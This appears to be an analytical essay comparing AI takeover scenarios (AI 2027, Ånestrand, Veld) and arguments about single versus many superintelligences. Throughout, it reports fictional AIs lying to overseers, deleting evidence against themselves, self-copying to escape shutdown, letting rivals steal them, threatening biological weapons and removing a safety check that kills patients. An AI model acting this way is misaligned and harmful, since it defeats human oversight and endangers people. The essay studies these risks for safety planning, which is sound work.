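In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 have been communicating, so they have to write to each other in English. Outside experts then isolate saved versions of the model from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies independently settle on the same simple lie, that their methods are too complicated for people to understand. But because they can't coordinate, they contradict each other on the details, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

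The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead. To restore it, the president shuts down the AI projects of the five companies behind OpenBrain and sells OpenBrain most of their computers, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what it is supposed to do. DeepCent-2 only pretends to do so, and in July 2028 it secretly admits this to Safer-4 and offers to betray China. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They again design a Consensus-1, this time to enforce their bargain. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing they negotiated an ordinary peace treaty. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls in a coup that its own AIs help organise.

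People survive in this ending, and most live well. But a very small group controls the AIs, so the world is still close to unipolar.

### A million weaker AIs on the loose

*AI 2027* follows the most advanced models, while *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) starts with weaker ones. Ånestrand isn't part of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, but his story branches off from that scenario in mid-2026, after somebody releases an open model that can pay for its own servers and copy itself. About 100,000 copies are running without human oversight by November 2026, and about a million by April 2027, doubling roughly every six weeks.

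These AIs have no common plan. In November 2026, 70% of them are trying to earn money, often for whoever released them. Another 20% work on cyberwarfare with state backing, 7% have miscellaneous goals, some of them kind, and 3%, or 3,000 of the 100,000, want to cause destruction. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, so they hunt the most harmful first. That keeps the destructive share small, but it never reaches zero, because some of the others turn destructive later. Most of the destructive AIs' attacks fail, since their hacking skills are about as good as a human professional's.

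Later, states use Agent-2 for cyberwarfare and copies of it leak, partly because people who rent out computers sell the model instead of reporting it. Soon most loose AIs are copies of Agent-2. Competing companies get it too, which cuts OpenBrain's lead to two months. Loose AIs therefore make it harder for one developer to stay far ahead, but they also give terrorists a strong model, and one terrorist group starts work on a biological weapon.

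The constant crises push the superpowers to cooperate, especially after Agent-4 breaks out in October 2027. The story ends with two politically balanced blocs expanding into the solar system together, under a treaty overseen by superintelligent AI. According to one reader's summary, Agent-4 comes to dominate the other loose AIs and gets its interests built into the AI that ultimately rules.

Ånestrand's AIs therefore serve as a long series of warnings. A commenter on *A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation*, a post with a similar theme, agreed that this kind of self-copying would probably help by making the public more concerned about alignment. But the effect seems modest in Ånestrand's scenario. In April 2027, with a million AIs loose, 8% of Americans call AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5% at the same point in *AI 2027*. Some people also side with the AIs,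 and a few million campaign for AI rights.

The start date of Ånestrand's story has passed. The agents that broke into real systems in the spring and summer of 2026 were running in tests set up by developers or a government institute, and they weren't paying for their own servers.

### Three companies a month apart

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a scenario by Steven Veld that makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. The first is that OpenBrain is only one month ahead of two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, at the start of 2027. The second is that Agent-4 resists when its developer decides to shut it down.

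In one scenario, three leading companies produce three different kinds of AI. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in an internal code that people can't read, because it is more efficient. Elaris, which has a reputation for reliability, keeps its model's reasoning in readable text until NeuroMorph's research on the inner workings of models helps it switch without making the model misbehave.

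The companies also need money to keep up with each other, so they sell powerful agents early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update its medication software. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, although it knows this could lead to overdoses, and four patients die. Protests follow. Congress requires the companies to hand over their best models for security tests and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI.

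Agent-4 appears in September 2027 and expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned. If it simply escaped, it would not have many computers, an excuse if caught, or a powerful ally. All three are available from DeepCent, which has already stolen Agent-2 and used it to build its own model, Deep-1, so Agent-4 quietly lets the next Chinese theft succeed.

Deep-1 is also misaligned, and by then it runs most of DeepCent's research. It agrees to work with Agent-4, although each AI would betray the other if it could win alone. To prevent that, they combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both into one organisation in which each depends on the other. Agent-4 also shares its research, which makes Deep-1 much more capable.

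### When AIs judge each other

In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's researchers suspect Agent-4. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Officials isolate the copies that do the testing so that they can't conspire with the rest. In a week the two AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. They search each other's memories, set each other tasks and look for signs of deception.

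Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already deleted the clearest evidence against itself, and it points to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human experts find the results ambiguous but judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

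Drexler hoped that AIs from different developers would expose each other's faults, and in this scenario one does. Its evidence isn't conclusive, but the government acts on it. The same test fails in China, where Deep-1 helps experts interpret the published results and persuades most of them to doubt the American verdict. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but by then its own model is almost as capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. Agent-4 copies itself to computers around the world before the freeze is complete.

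In November Agent-4 publishes its own weights and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It claims the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and it offers to help them keep up. The American government threatens to sanction any country that hosts Agent-4. It offers 15% of America's AI computing power to countries that accept inspections, and gives its closest allies votes on the most important AI decisions. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4 anyway. Some let it run weapons systems, and it secretly gains access to others.

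Agent-4 and Deep-2 then estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%. They could gather more resources first, but Elara-3 is improving faster because the United States has far more computing power. AIs in titotal's model face the same dilemma. Agent-4 and Deep-2 try to increase tension between countries, hoping for a war that would improve their chances. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. But the United States retaliates only against Iran's drones, so the two AIs decide to negotiate.

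### What a 10% chance was worth

Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell Elara-3 that they have conventional and biological weapons and will use them unless they get a deal. They will leave the Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% for the United States and its allies.

This is a large concession to opponents who would probably lose a war. In Goldstein's bargaining model, an AI with a 10% chance of victory should accept any share above 10%. The other side expects 90% of whatever the war leaves undamaged, so it should accept only 25% if war would destroy at least 72% of what is at stake, and otherwise hold out for more. According to Veld, Elara-3 accepts because it hates the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a guaranteed smaller share to the risk of losing everything. Someone who mainly wants to survive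 and keep the Earth may find a quarter of the universe almost as good as all of it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care much more about each extra galaxy, so they can credibly threaten a war they expect to lose.

Neither side can trust the other to keep the deal, because Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to defeat both opponents. The AIs therefore design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. The public learns only about an arms control treaty, which Consensus-1 will also enforce. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't tell the countries that rely on them.

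Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Until inspectors have a less disruptive way to check what computers are doing, governments enforce the rules by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. They also have to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total and watch for secret biological weapons. Veld writes that these measures work only because people had invested in the technology beforehand.

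Consensus-1 keeps the bargain. People settle distant galaxies but have permanently lost three-quarters of space. China's government is one of several that fall after Deep-2 and Agent-4 abandon them.

### What Veld concluded

Veld expects a close race between several companies to increase the pressure to neglect safety, bring powerful AI to the public sooner, and produce a wider variety of AIs. He gives the added pressure little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*. The earlier release, by contrast, makes people angry and attentive, so they react more strongly when they hear about Agent-4.

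Variety makes it more likely that at least one company builds an aligned AI, and also that at least one builds a misaligned one. Suppose each company independently has a 40% chance of building an aligned AI and otherwise builds a misaligned one. Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 40% to 78%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 60% to 94%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of AI has the advantage when both exist.

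Veld gives aligned and misaligned AIs two advantages each. An aligned AI is telling the truth when it says it is aligned, while a false story will eventually show inconsistencies. It can also get help from people, if they work out which AI to trust. A misaligned AI is freer to do harm, which helps it most in fields where attacking is easier than defending. It can also act at once, while an aligned AI may have to ask permission or obey the law. Agent-4, for example, secretly helps criminals so that governments will want its help against crime.

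In the story, human help matters most. Agent-4 is the better hacker and liar for most of the autumn, but Elara-3 has more computers. The truth matters less because Agent-4 influences the evidence. Veld writes that with more time before Elara-3 overtook them, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have exploited whichever field most favoured attackers and eventually taken over.

He also noticed that some traits, such as honesty and giving good advice, reproduce themselves. Elaris trains an early model to be honest about its own behaviour, so its developers notice when later versions start to go wrong and can correct them. The American government makes better decisions once it consults Elara-3, while governments that consult Agent-4 or Deep-2 make worse ones. Veld warns that other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty.

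Veld's last conclusion is that even enemies can often do better by cooperating, but they need a way to commit to a deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 rely on mutual dependence. Later the AIs rely on inspectors, and finally on Consensus-1, which Veld compares to a government that people set up to stop their neighbours from stealing. He first tried an ending without such an AI, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, and found problems with both. He took the idea from *AI 2027* and doesn't know whether it keeps coming back because of something real or because he couldn't imagine an alternative.

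Kokotajlo commented that the sequence of upheaval and treaty was slightly too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises his group runs, in which people play governments and companies. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. He also admitted that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and that he hadn't thought carefully about how two misaligned AIs might cooperate after a theft.

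### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Developers and lead | Do AIs ally? | What defenders do | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: Sable | One company, with no close rival | Only copies of Sable | Too little, too late | Sable takes over and people die out |
| Clymer | One company, and spies who get a copy | Only copies of U3 | Fight each other, then resist | U3 rules, and the few survivors live in confinement |
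| Kokotajlo and colleagues: race | One leader, with China two to three months behind | Yes, the American and Chinese AIs | Worried researchers lose a vote | A joint successor kills nearly everyone |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: slowdown | China catches up, then falls behind | An aligned AI makes a deal with a misaligned one | Separate the copies, shut down Agent-4, merge companies | A few people control the strongest AI, and a misaligned AI gets part of space |
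| Ånestrand | A lead that leaks shrink to two months | A few do, but most follow their own goals | Hunt harmful AIs and monitor computing power | Two blocs under a treaty |
| AI Futures Project: Veld | Three American companies a month apart, with China six months behind | Two misaligned AIs, which then make a deal with an aligned one | Test AIs, shut one down, merge companies, agree a treaty | Misaligned AIs get 75% of space |

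In all three stories with two or more superhuman AIs from different developers, the AIs eventually reach an agreement. None contains the betrayal between misaligned allies that titotal expected, although Veld gives Agent-4 and Deep-2 a reason for it and a way to prevent it. People also do better in the stories where they use their lead in computing power before an AI takes that lead. A scenario in which the allied AIs betray each other would be useful.

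The defenders' behaviour varies across these scenarios at least as much as the number of AIs. The two endings of *AI 2027* begin with the same companies, the same lead and the same misaligned AI, but nearly everyone dies in only one of them. The endings differ because of a committee's decision, but this doesn't show that the decision matters more than whether there is a rival, because the committee members who want to continue are afraid of losing to China.

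### How much a scenario can show

Writing a scenario can show that a sequence of events fits together or reveal a step that doesn't. For example, the flaw in Agent-4's quiet surrender became clear when Veld asked what an AI in its position would do instead. His story also gives a concrete reason why stealing a rival's AI could be dangerous to the thief.

A scenario can't show that its sequence of events is likely. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given those before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as something like their mode, or single most likely path, but also as one of many possible futures, and they write that much of it is guesswork. The most likely path can still be improbable, just as 7 is the most common total from two dice but comes up only one time in six.

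Whether the leading AI has a close rival depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In *AI 2027*, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything during 2027, but *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. By Bostrom's reasoning, a leader with a six-month head start would still have a close rival if this transition took a year, but not if it took ten weeks. The range in *AI 2027* therefore allows for either outcome.

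Comparing Veld's story with *AI 2027* doesn't isolate the effect of having more companies either. Besides his two main changes, Veld made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AIs more persuasive. He says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. A story with the same three companies, but with alignment as hard as in *AI 2027*, could end with three misaligned AIs dividing the universe among themselves and excluding humans.

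At the story's most important moment, Veld also chose whether the treaty held. He wrote that either outcome was plausible, that he found it hard to say which was more likely, and that he had the treaty hold largely because that version was easier to model. If it had collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have tried to take over, and a world war would have followed. Authors probably avoid long wars because they are harder to model, so treaties may be overrepresented in their stories.

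Agreement among these scenarios is weak evidence too, because they borrow from each other. Veld and Ånestrand both started from *AI 2027*, and its authors advised Veld, so the treaties in their scenarios are not independent forecasts. The tabletop exercises provide somewhat separate evidence because the players make their own choices, but they have all been told that powerful AI is arriving.

Events can test the early parts of a scenario. *AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead of the others in late 2025. Epoch AI's index of public test scores suggests that the real gap is closer to Veld's one month, since a model typically holds the top place for about seven weeks. One of Veld's readers argued that the public would forget four hospital deaths within days and that perhaps 10,000 deaths would be needed to change policy. The incidents of 2026 killed nobody, yet they led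 to pauses, investigations and three draft laws in Congress. This response was stronger than the reader expected but slower than in Veld's story, where Congress acts within weeks. No event so far has tested what two superhuman AIs would do if they met.

The fictional companies also leave out important differences in how real developers behave. Another reader pointed out that a story in which Google led might go differently from one in which OpenAI or Anthropic did, and he wanted a separate scenario for each possible leader. The order of the companies behind the leader could matter as well.

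Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sets out five scenarios, each with two possible endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI automates AI research and ability grows fast or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. One of its conclusions is that open-weight models encourage innovation and keep power from concentrating but require strong defences against misuse. Ånestrand's story illustrates the same trade-off in more detail.

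A planner can use the ten endings to look for measures that would help in most of them, though the endings aren't equally likely and don't help predict which will happen. Good records of where AI chips are, for example, would have helped people find Ånestrand's loose AIs and enforce both versions of the Consensus-1 treaty. They would have done little against Agent-5 in the race ending, because the owners of the computers it ran on knew where those computers were and trusted Agent-5.

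## Whether a world of many AIs would last, and whether it is safer

The rival AIs in Veld's scenario end up under Consensus-1, a single enforcer that they design together. A world of many AIs might therefore be only a stage on the way to one ruling power. How long it would last is a separate question from how safe people would be in it, since even a cruel arrangement can be very stable.

Many AIs could become one if the strongest conquered the others, as in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. They could also merge, as Dai suggested, or sign a treaty that gives one enforcer power over all of them. Or one actor could grow until the others no longer mattered.

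### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could become dominant without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which raises output further, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In Davidson's simplest model, growth is proportional to size. Suppose two blocs that don't trade produce 60% and 40% of the world's output and initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger bloc has 69% of output after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. The formula gives infinite output soon after that, so real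 growth would have to level off before then.

If other countries traded with each other, a country would need to start with more than half of the world's output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

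A country with more than half of world output could stop trading and withstand the losses, though they would be large because no country can make advanced chips alone. In Davidson's illustration, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The leader still has more than half of what remains, and if its economy doubles every year or faster, it soon recovers. Threatening to stop trading might also be enough to win a trade deal that preserves its lead.

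Davidson doubts that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, mainly because other countries could copy its technology. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that others had invented. Selling AI services would also spread the technology. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

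A reader who commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected much less copying once AIs do the research, because no people would know the important secrets and a human spy couldn't join a company made up entirely of AIs. On this view, even a small country could outgrow everyone else if its automated research had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and other countries neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

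Davidson also considered a single company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines. If these could double every month by building more of themselves, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If they took a year to double, they would be worth only about $1.7 trillion by then. Davidson first expected a doubling time of about a year and thought this route unlikely. He later judged it more plausible, because AI might already be far beyond human level by the time the company started building.

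A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the rest can be captured only in space. A country with 90% of the world's output could claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after other countries had copied its technology. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

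### What could keep several powers in being

Rivals can see a leader growing and combine against it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who calls the two futures AI monotheism and AI polytheism, made this argument in January 2026 using strategy games such as Civilization. A player who gets ahead of the computer's empires usually wins easily, because a bigger empire grows faster, but human opponents notice the lead and form an alliance. If four AIs have 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the world's power, the strongest can beat any one of the others but not all three together.

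But the alliance has to hold. If the strongest AI wins over the second-strongest with a good offer, the two together have 65%. An AI that could make binding promises to its allies could also make them to the leader, so whatever helps AIs form a defensive alliance also helps them merge.

Millidge thinks several powers are more likely than one, partly because long training runs slow down self-improvement. If each new model takes three to six months to train, a developer seven weeks ahead is less than one model ahead.

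Mutual dependence also helps a world of many AIs last, because countries that make essential parts for chip factories could refuse to supply a leader that threatened them. Defenders may also have an easier task than a would-be ruler. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) argues that rivals need only enough technology to resist domination, which usually takes less time to develop than the technology to dominate. But that probably isn't true of defenses against a pandemic.

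Rules that many AIs agree on need somebody to enforce them, so law is not a fully independent safeguard. If the parties enforce the rules together, a strong enough coalition can break them. An enforcer that no coalition could defeat would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, however many AIs it governed.

### The case for a single power

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by Scott Alexander, makes the best-known argument that competition itself is the danger. Moloch is a god to whom, according to the Bible, people sacrificed children. Alexander used the name for any competition in which some get ahead by sacrificing something valuable and the others have to copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up where they started, but without the thing they gave up. He imagined rats making art on an island with plenty of food. Once the island is full, rats that spend that time looking for food raise more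 young, and eventually nobody makes art.

A small disadvantage is enough to erode a large majority. If 99% of the rats make art and leave 2% fewer surviving young per generation than the rest, they will fall to half the population after about 230 generations. That would take rats decades, but AIs that copied themselves every week would get there in less than four and a half years.

For AI, this means alignment at the start might not last. Millidge worries that AIs that spend some resources on people could lose ground to ones like Carlsmith's locusts. AIs that keep learning from one another might also drift away from human values even without competitive pressure. Alexander's remedy, which he compared to a gardener, was a single superintelligence with human values and enough power to stop the competition everywhere.

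Critics think Scott Alexander exaggerated how ruthless competition has to be. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are even slightly unselfish, say 95% selfish instead of 100%. In Alexander's example of rats competing on an island, art would survive if the artistic rats kept the others away from some of the food and the others lost 3% of their young as a result. Alexander accepted that coordination can restrain competition, as when governments ban child labour. The disagreement is about whether AIs and people could maintain such rules without a ruler.

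Several readers also objected to a passage where he presented the case for monarchy. Even a king faces competition, because he depends on generals and officials and has to keep offering them more than anyone who wants to replace him would. A superintelligence might not need such supporters, which would free it from competition but also mean that nobody could remove it if its values were slightly wrong.

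The risk from many actors having dangerous weapons is another reason to prefer one power. If each actor with a civilisation-ending weapon has a 0.01% chance of using it in any year, the combined risk is about 0.1% a year with ten actors and about 9.5% with a thousand. War between AIs would endanger people too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma", because nobody can predict how several superintelligent systems would interact, but competing companies and countries might never accept just one.

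### The case for many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that some AIs would be aligned in a world with many, but they think people could have influence even if most weren't. Small states often influence larger ones by joining coalitions, and people might do the same if their support could decide a contest between AIs. This requires people to have something an AI wants, such as factories, legal authority or control of computers.

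Millidge adds that a world of many AIs gives developers more chances to learn. If the first superhuman AI turns out badly but can't dominate everyone, its successors may be better. Today's societies survive with some criminals because most people cooperate and help restrain them.

Wu compares one AI and many in a worst, a best and an intermediate case, and prefers many each time. In the worst case, all the AIs are hostile, but one might still protect people from extermination because their deaths would benefit a rival. In the best case, the AIs mean well but may misunderstand what people want and, for example, drug them to make them happy. If there were only one AI, its mistake would affect everyone, but if there were many, the others could correct or punish the one that made it. In the intermediate case, people would ally with the AIs that support them.

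This comparison is fairer than most because it compares similar cases, but Wu defines competition as a stable situation in which no AI can destroy or control another, which rules out a successful surprise attack by definition. In the worst case, AIs might also kill people in a war over something else, even without trying to exterminate them.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds decentralised technology, accepts that a world of many AIs could suffer from dangerous weapons, constant takeover attempts and failed cooperation. It argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of one central power. Such a power could fix one set of values permanently, stagnate, or attract ruthless people who compete to control it. A single flaw could make the whole system fail, and fewer outsiders would be checking its AI for deception. Rival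 states might also attack before the central power was complete.

That last danger complicates the common claim that having many developers causes a race. A developer has the strongest reason to neglect safety if it believes the winner will rule everyone. If being six months late only means losing customers, it can take more care. So competition is most dangerous when several developers are racing and all expect only one to remain.

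### A small group in control

AIs that do exactly as their owners wish could still help those owners seize power, though both sides of this argument tend to assume that the important question is what the AIs want. In Gultasli's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson warns that advanced AI could transform the foundations of democracy. With enough obedient AIs, a few people could seize a country without the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup today. Better alignment therefore makes a takeover by AI less likely, but it can make it easier for the AI's owners to take over.

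Such a coup could also end a multipolar world. Davidson thought the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the others was that its companies would keep selling technology abroad. A small group with full control of the economy could stop those sales.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if one project gained such a large lead that it became, in effect, the world's government. In a private project, the AI would probably answer to the chief executive or the board, and the chief executive might use the AI to outwit the board. The government of the company's country would probably step in first, since it has an army and can watch what the company does. A government project would face no such check at home, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making parts to get access to the AI.

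Forethought therefore suggests that, if this outcome is likely enough to plan for, a coalition of democracies should run the project under a temporary agreement. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, so that none could outvote the others by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a worldwide vote partly because 64% of people surveyed in 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

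The proposal puts several governments inside the project, which makes a dictator less likely. But a project that includes most of the powerful countries and the whole chip supply chain leaves few outsiders who could restrain it.

The number of AIs doesn't determine whether people are in charge. Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people could permanently lose power to one AI or to many, and that what matters is whether they "have been left out". Human rulers could also leave people out. If three AIs obeyed three billionaires, the world would be multipolar, but nearly everyone would be powerless.

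### What the comparison depends on

Advocates often compare the best version of the world they favor with the worst version of the alternative. Alexander's gardener has human values, while the competitors he describes lose theirs. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a world of many AIs in which people and AIs develop better institutions, and uses totalitarian states as examples of central power. A fair comparison would also include a gardener who rules as a dictator and a world in which many AIs are at war.

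The number of AIs matters too. Millidge distinguishes a few powerful AIs, which can watch one another and form alliances, from a huge population under pressure to multiply. The coalition argument fits the first case better and Alexander's fits the second, so both could be right. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, judges that the United States and China are firmly ahead but that the race may become multipolar if current trends continue.

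Time also matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a single gamble on one AI could be safer than a world of many with persistent conflict. Suppose an aligned ruler would keep people safe forever and a misaligned one would end their chances at once, while a world of many carries the same risk of catastrophe every decade. The table shows how long the world of many would remain the better bet for survival:

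| Risk per decade with many AIs | Single AI has a 10% chance of being aligned | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 years | 135 years | 21 years |
| 1% | 2,290 years | 690 years | 105 years |

If a single AI would probably be misaligned, even a fairly dangerous world of many AIs would remain the better option for centuries, and people could use that time to learn how to build a more trustworthy AI. If alignment were nearly solved, the advantage of having many AIs could disappear within a lifetime, unless the people who controlled the single AI were dangerous.

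The remaining disagreements are largely about facts:

| Question | One power looks safer if | Many look safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would the strongest AI serve? | People in general | Itself or a few people |
| Is attack easier than defence? | Yes, so any one actor could cause a catastrophe | No, so the others could contain it |
| Do the AIs have different faults? | No, so extra AIs add little protection | Yes, so some could expose or resist the others |
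| How strongly does competition punish care for people? | Strongly, and no agreement holds | Weakly, or agreements hold |
| Can people correct mistakes? | Yes, because the ruler stays answerable to them | Only while no one rules |

The balance between attack and defence affects both stability and safety. If defence is strong, several powers can survive and a single bad AI does limited damage. If attack is easy, a world of many AIs would be dangerous and probably short-lived, and people's safety would depend mostly on which power won.
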